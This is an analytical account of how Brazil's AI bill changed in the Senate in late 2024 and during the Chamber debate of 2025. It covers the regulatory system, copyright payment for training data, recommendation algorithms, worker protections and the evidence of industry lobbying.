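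By December, according to Zanatta and Rielli, the bill required human review only for high-risk systems and provided that companies "may" carry out a preliminary assessment. Vainzof got much of what he had asked for on both points. His objection to universal human participation was strong, since few people need a person to review a spam filter. Making the assessment optional is harder to justify on the same grounds, because a company that never checks its system's risk may not realise that the stricter duties apply to it.

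The right to an explanation also has limits. Companies can withhold trade secrets, and the bill ties all three high-risk rights to the current state of technology. Wagner Meira Júnior, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, warned the CTIA in July that explaining how a system works can reveal part of the developer's intellectual property, and that an explanation which satisfies one person may mean nothing to another. The bill requires simple and accessible language, but regulators and courts would still have to decide how much a company can keep secret.

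### How the SIA works and who shaped it

In his June speech, Zanatta said that the SIA reflected his organisation's 2022 proposals for polycentric regulation. The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) coordinates the system, and the existing sector regulators supervise AI in their own fields. A permanent council called CRIA produces guidelines and gives the regulators a forum for cooperation, including through agreements with civil society. A committee of experts and scientists, CECIA, guides and supervises the technical and scientific side of AI development.

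Under this arrangement, the health regulator Anvisa would oversee a diagnostic program, and the Central Bank would oversee a bank's AI system. The ANPD would set general rules, including procedures for impact assessments, and represent Brazil in international AI bodies. It would also cover sectors that have no regulator of their own, such as retail, so it would probably supervise the program that ranks applicants for shop jobs.

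The SIA spreads regulation among several connected bodies, but Zanatta's 2022 proposals were mostly about strengthening public-interest groups. The system mainly organises cooperation between state bodies, which is closer to what Fernando Filgueiras recommended on the same panel. Civil society can take part through CRIA, but Zanatta and Rielli mention no funding for participating groups in their account of the system.

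Others could also claim credit for the design. In October 2023 Laura Schertel Mendes, the jurists' rapporteur, described their draft to the CTIA as a "hybrid" of a central coordinating authority and sector regulators, according to Senado Federal's *5ª* (2023). Bruno Bioni told the same hearing that a coordinating authority was compatible with decentralised regulation. Zanatta and Rielli later wrote that Data Privacy Brasil had helped draft the jurists' text through Bioni. His seat on the commission gave the organisation a more direct way to influence the design than Zanatta's testimony did.

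Business groups pushed in a similar direction for different reasons. Zanatta and Rielli reported that the Senate dropped the idea of a centralised enforcement authority in mid-2024. They also reported that companies in various industries had focused heavily on the role of sector regulators because they did not want a new agency to hold so much power. In the June debate, Vainzof welcomed the stronger role for existing regulators but still preferred the British approach, which relied on those regulators to apply shared principles. Kaufman, who was not speaking for business, wanted sector regulators to lead and suggested a rotating secretariat in place of a central authority. João Brant, the federal government's secretary for digital policy, said the government's own proposals drew on contributions from 19 ministries. Business groups got the role for sector regulators that they wanted, but a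 central coordinator remained.

The expert committee matches Zanatta's June request more closely. Nunes said that the version under debate only suggested such a body, and both he and the federal prosecutor Marcos Antônio da Silva Costa also asked for it to become a formal part of the SIA. The committee had that status by December, but because three speakers had made much the same request, Zanatta can claim only a share of the credit. Data Privacy Brasil still sought changes to the SIA, devoting about twenty pages of its proposals to the Chamber to the system as part of its suggestions for improving the bill's legal drafting (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025).

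## The dispute over industry lobbying in late 2024

On 28 November 2024 Gomes presented the version of the bill that he hoped the CTIA would approve within days. Data Privacy Brasil backed it in an unsigned statement of 3 December, Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024). The association said that this version sought a balance between innovation and fundamental rights, although it regretted the setbacks for workers. It also accused powerful parts of industry, both traditional manufacturers and the large technology platforms, of trying to dilute the text by:

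- deleting the chapter on copyright;
- freeing several stages of development and prototyping from basic impact-assessment duties;
- deleting a rule on algorithms that select content to hold people's attention, where their recommendations could cause harm.

The bill kept its copyright chapter but dropped the rule on recommendation algorithms. It also gave developers a broad exemption for work done before a product reaches the market, though they had probably won most of it before the final week.

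### From the November text to the vote

Senators had filed 149 amendments by 28 November, according to a Senado Federal transcript, and 198 a week later, according to the Senado Federal record of the committee's next vote. The political news site Congresso em Foco reported that the committee had planned to vote on the bill on 3 December, but opposition and government members objected to two points, and Gomes gave them 48 hours to respond. He issued further changes the same day, and the committee approved the bill on 5 December.

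The full Senate changed almost nothing in the bill five days later. Senators proposed another 45 amendments but withdrew 14, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. According to the Senado Federal record, the only change was to the wording of Article 44. Senators also withdrew every request for a separate vote on a particular passage, so they never voted separately on copyright or recommendation algorithms. The record notes votes against the bill by several senators, including Cleitinho and Eduardo Girão.

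### Copyright and the cost of training AI

Developers train generative AI on text, images and sound, much of it under copyright. According to Zanatta and Rielli, the approved text requires developers to publish a summary of the protected works they have used and to pay the rights holders, who can also forbid uses that conflict with their interests. Rights holders can negotiate payment collectively. The payment must be reasonable and take account of the company's size, and only holders living in Brazil qualify for it. Research bodies, museums, archives, libraries and educational institutions are exempt if they obtain the works lawfully, have no commercial purpose and use no more than they need.

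In a joint letter of 3 December, *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (Brasscom, 2024), 22 business associations warned that the bill's copyright rules could make AI development in Brazil unviable. The signatories included Brasscom, which represents information technology companies, and agricultural bodies such as the national association of garlic growers. They objected to requirements that companies pay whenever they trained a system for commercial purposes and disclose their training data. They expected the rules to lead to fewer models trained in Brazilian Portuguese and worse tools for farmers, researchers and customer service. They wanted the Senate to delete the copyright chapter and discuss the subject separately, or to declare training lawful and let rights holders opt out, as in the European Union.

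Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer and visiting lecturer at a law school in Vitória, had made a related argument to the CTIA in September. He said that access to a wide range of lawfully available data makes AI systems safer and more reliable as well as more profitable, according to the transcript (Senado Federal, *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial*, 2024).

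The associations gave no estimate of what the payments would cost, so their claim that development would become unviable is hard to assess. The approved text requires only a summary of the protected works and safeguards trade secrets. Their concern about location is more persuasive. They noted that Singapore and Japan broadly allow training. If large companies can train their models there, the payment rule might fall mainly on smaller Brazilian developers. An opt-out would reduce that problem, but creators would have to protect their own work from companies they may not know about.

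Senator Marcos Rogério proposed removing the copyright rules because the issue was complex and needed detailed analysis, but Gomes rejected the amendment. Well-known artists, including Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres, had also lobbied the senators by letter. Zanatta and Rielli counted the copyright chapter among civil society's main victories.

### Development before a product reaches the market

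The National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Brazil's main industrial employers' body, had presented its case at the same September hearing. Its lawyer, Christina Aires, said that much industrial AI passes information from one machine to another, uses no personal data and poses no risk to people. She accepted risk-based regulation but wanted it to begin when a product entered the market. Otherwise, she said, developers would have to write programs with a regulator sitting beside them. She asked the senators to exempt the development of all systems until they entered the market, not only those built purely for research.

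The approved text does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, as long as developers follow consumer, environmental and data protection law. Zanatta and Rielli list this exemption among the parts that Gomes kept from the November version, and they do not report the late expansion that their association had feared.

Developers must still complete an algorithmic impact assessment before launching a high-risk system. A company could build and test a program for ranking job applicants without an assessment, but could not sell it until the assessment was done. The CNI's position is reasonable for prototypes that never affect anyone, but a company may discover a biased design only when it is expensive to change. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the bill's ban on developing excessive-risk systems, because most development happens before a product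 is on sale.

### Recommendation algorithms and "information integrity"

A recommendation algorithm predicts which posts or videos will hold a user's attention and shows those first. The November text treated some of these systems as high-risk, so platforms would have had to assess their effects on fundamental rights. Gomes then accepted an amendment by Marcos Rogério that took them off the high-risk list, according to an investigation by the Brazilian news outlet Núcleo, which appeared in English as the Pulitzer Center's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024). The high-risk classification had been the large technology companies' main concern, and they had lobbied intensely over it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana*.

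Other late changes would make it hard for regulators to put these algorithms back on the list. Under a new Article 77, only a separate law may regulate how online content circulates where free expression is at stake, including through AI that moderates or recommends posts. Gomes removed risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism from the grounds for identifying new high-risk uses. In a change that affects far more than social media, he also dropped a duty on developers of generative AI to look for and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and information integrity before selling their systems.

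The bill defines information integrity as the result of an information ecosystem that provides reliable, diverse and accurate information. Opposition senators feared that the government could use the concept to censor platforms. Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders replied that the concept was about making systems more reliable and should not be used to make platforms moderate individual posts.

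Zanatta told Núcleo that the concept was new and that specialists did not all understand it the same way. He said negotiations with companies had dragged on because the government insisted on keeping the concept in at least some parts of the bill. He added that the CNI "really has significant influence on this project", but that it was too early to know what the Chamber would do.

His remark about the lack of a shared definition partly supports the critics' objection, because companies cannot easily prepare for a high-risk label that depends on a concept whose meaning experts dispute. The lack of a definition is a weaker reason for removing recommendation algorithms from the list, since the November text identified them by their function and the harm they could do. The approved text keeps the definition of information integrity, but few duties still depend on it.

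### Workers and the list of high-risk uses

The worker protections had already been removed by 28 November. Zanatta and Rielli wrote that Gomes removed them in response to requests from the CNI. The deleted provisions covered mass layoffs and workers' participation in impact assessments. In an opinion article for Brasil de Fato, Jonas Valente and Helena Martins of Diracom, a member of the CDR, reported that Gomes had also cut a rule guaranteeing human review of automated decisions that affect workers.

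The loss of that last rule may matter less than it appears, because systems used to hire, promote, evaluate or dismiss people are still high-risk, so workers would have a right to human review under the general rules. Nothing similar replaces the provisions on layoffs and participation, but the approved text directs regulators to work with the labour ministry on guidelines that should reduce harm to workers and encourage training and collective agreements.

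Data Privacy Brasil argued that the cuts weakened the protection from automation that the constitution promises workers. Aires had cited the same promise in September, but she thought training was the best way to fulfil it because trained workers could move to new roles and use the new tools. Training may help people keep a job or find another, but it gives them no say in how an employer introduces AI. Marcos Rogério called the remaining worker provisions excessive bureaucracy and wanted to remove them, but Gomes refused.

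The CNI was less successful on the list of high-risk uses. Aires wanted it to be exhaustive, so that companies could tell from the law itself which systems carried extra duties. Other business groups had earlier asked for more. The Coalizão pela Inovação e Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial, an alliance that included Abes and Fecomercio, set out its position in a November 2023 open letter, *A regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil deve levar em conta*. The alliance opposed sorting uses into risk categories in advance, preferred sector rules based on shared principles, and asked senators to consider Bill 21/2020. It cited the civil aviation agency, which had issued 4,098 regulatory acts since 2006, as an example of existing expertise.

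Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade association in Washington, suggested a compromise at the September hearing. She said that if senators kept the criteria for identifying high-risk systems, they could provide for a public consultation on them, perhaps with six months for companies and others to respond.

Gomes let regulators keep the power to add high-risk uses, a power Zanatta and Rielli considered crucial. They wrote that the federal government may have supported pressure to weaken it. Valente and Helena Martins said more definitely that the government had changed sides after its economic and industry ministries joined the talks. Núcleo reported that the government's official position favoured an open list, while the industry ministry wanted more legal certainty for investors. These accounts are compatible if the ministries disagreed.

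Letting regulators add uses to the list can make planning harder for companies. With a closed list, however, Congress would have to pass a new law each time a dangerous use appeared, which can take a long time, as it has with the present bill.

### How the criticism fits with the support

In their December analysis, Zanatta and Rielli criticised the concessions to private interests but said they viewed the committee's consensus "very positively" and urged both houses to pass the bill without further setbacks.

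These positions are consistent if the question was whether the bill was better than none. The bill still contained graded duties, rights for affected people, payment for creators and a system of regulators. Voting it down would not have brought back the worker protections, and the next draft might have been weaker. Brasil de Fato reported that Paula Guedes of the CDR also said approval was urgent.

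Zanatta and Rielli's account of what the bill had lost was less complete. They reported Article 77 and the narrower grounds for adding high-risk uses, but did not mention that Gomes had deleted the rule on recommendation algorithms, which the association had publicly defended on 3 December. They also praised the agreement as a democratic achievement while attributing some of its terms to business pressure. Both descriptions can be accurate, but readers could have concluded that the association had lost less than it had.

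Supporting the bill also had a political downside. When Gomes presented his report on 5 December, he emphasised that the CDR supported it, along with the banking federation Febraban and Fiesp, the industry federation of São Paulo state. Civil society's endorsement made it easier for him to present the concessions as part of a fair compromise. But refusing to endorse the bill so close to the vote could have helped the senators who wanted a delay.

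### How strong is the evidence of lobbying?

Much of industry's lobbying was public. The CNI argued its case in a recorded hearing, and the business associations signed their letters. The industry ministry confirmed to Núcleo that it had met the CNI about the bill. It said the CNI had also taken its proposals directly to the Senate, which did not accept them in full. None of this was improper, and Data Privacy Brasil also tried to persuade senators.

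Gomes's reasons for particular changes are harder to establish. The people who claim he cut the worker protections at the CNI's request opposed the cuts, but they followed the negotiations closely and their account fits what Aires had said in September. The reason for taking recommendation algorithms off the high-risk list is less certain. Companies wanted the change, but opposition senators objected on political grounds to anything they saw as censorship and might have demanded it anyway.

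Some reporting suggests that companies had a more direct role in writing the text. Anonymous Senate sources told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies were drafting amendments for senators, but the published account does not link any particular amendment to a company. Laís Martins (2025), in *Brazil’s AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*, reported that senators travelled to Washington in March 2024 and met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as US officials and think-tank staff. Two of those senators later filed dozens of amendments, some in identical language. The shared wording suggests a common draft, but a senator's adviser or a think tank could have written it as easily as a company.

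Núcleo also asked the Senate for the names of outside visitors to the committee's sessions from 3 to 5 December. The security department refused, saying the names were personal information under the data protection law. The Chamber, however, answers similar requests. The lists could have shown which lobbyists attended, but not what they asked for or whether anyone agreed.

A year later, Núcleo counted 75 government-relations staff at 15 large technology companies in Brazil, according to Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025). Meta employed at least 19 of them, and two-thirds of the 75 had previously worked for public bodies. The journalists found them by following LinkedIn's recommendations from one profile to the next. They included only people who described their own work as government relations, so they may have missed some staff.

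The staff count is good evidence that the companies were able to lobby, but weak evidence of what they did about this bill. About half of the staff joined between 2021 and 2023, when the companies were fighting the platform regulation bill known as the Fake News Bill. The count also leaves out trade associations, and Núcleo found that technology companies had worked on the AI bill mostly through associations, law firms and established lobbying groups.

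### Advocacy in the Chamber from 2025

In August 2025, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) wrote to the members of the Chamber's special committee to ask for meetings in Brasília and offer two briefings, on rights and on risk classification. In the risk briefing, the CDR treated the list of prohibited uses as open to additions but not removals. It also warned that large groups could avoid their legal duties by buying small firms that had already developed high-risk systems.

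The following month Data Privacy Brasil sent its own proposals. It wanted people to have a right to object to the use of their personal data for training AI, whatever the system's level of risk. The data protection law already contains a right to object, but the association said that this right worked poorly, and that X, LinkedIn and Meta had begun using people's data for training by default. It also asked the deputies to define "vulnerable group" and to require AI for national defence to comply with due process and the bill's principles.

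The association returned to information integrity with a different argument, criticising the bill for lacking specific tools against AI-generated disinformation, such as mandatory labels for altered content, audits and public education. None of the document's seven chapters is devoted to labour or copyright, although both had been prominent in the Senate dispute.

In October 2025 three of the association's researchers, Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, published *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, a study of the Chamber's hearings that they said did not express the association's institutional position. They classified the speakers at the 11 hearings with outside guests as 33.1% private sector, 27.7% government, 21.6% civil society and 15% academia.

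These figures average the percentages from each hearing, so a hearing with few speakers counts as much as one with many. They add up to less than 100%, and academia's average, calculated from the study's figures for each hearing, is 17.6%. Civil society had no speakers at four hearings, including the one on competitiveness and both on infrastructure, but made up 80% of the speakers at the second hearing on copyright.

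Copyright was one of the most heated subjects. Cultural groups and publishers supported payment for the use of copyrighted works in AI training. Most technology companies said that obtaining licences in advance was impractical. They proposed an electronic opt-out, with any payment either based on what AI systems produced or managed through collective schemes. The companies had asked for much the same in their letter of December 2024.

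The researchers did not examine whether groups that spoke as civil society were independent of companies, though they acknowledged the concern that corporate interests might capture the hearings. Zanatta pointed out to Agência Pública in November 2025 that Brazil has no law regulating lobbying. He said that lobbying was not a crime in itself, but objected to private dinners abroad and to outsiders drafting texts for a legislator's aide to present. He said such things did happen in Brazil, but his published remarks do not connect them to the AI bill.
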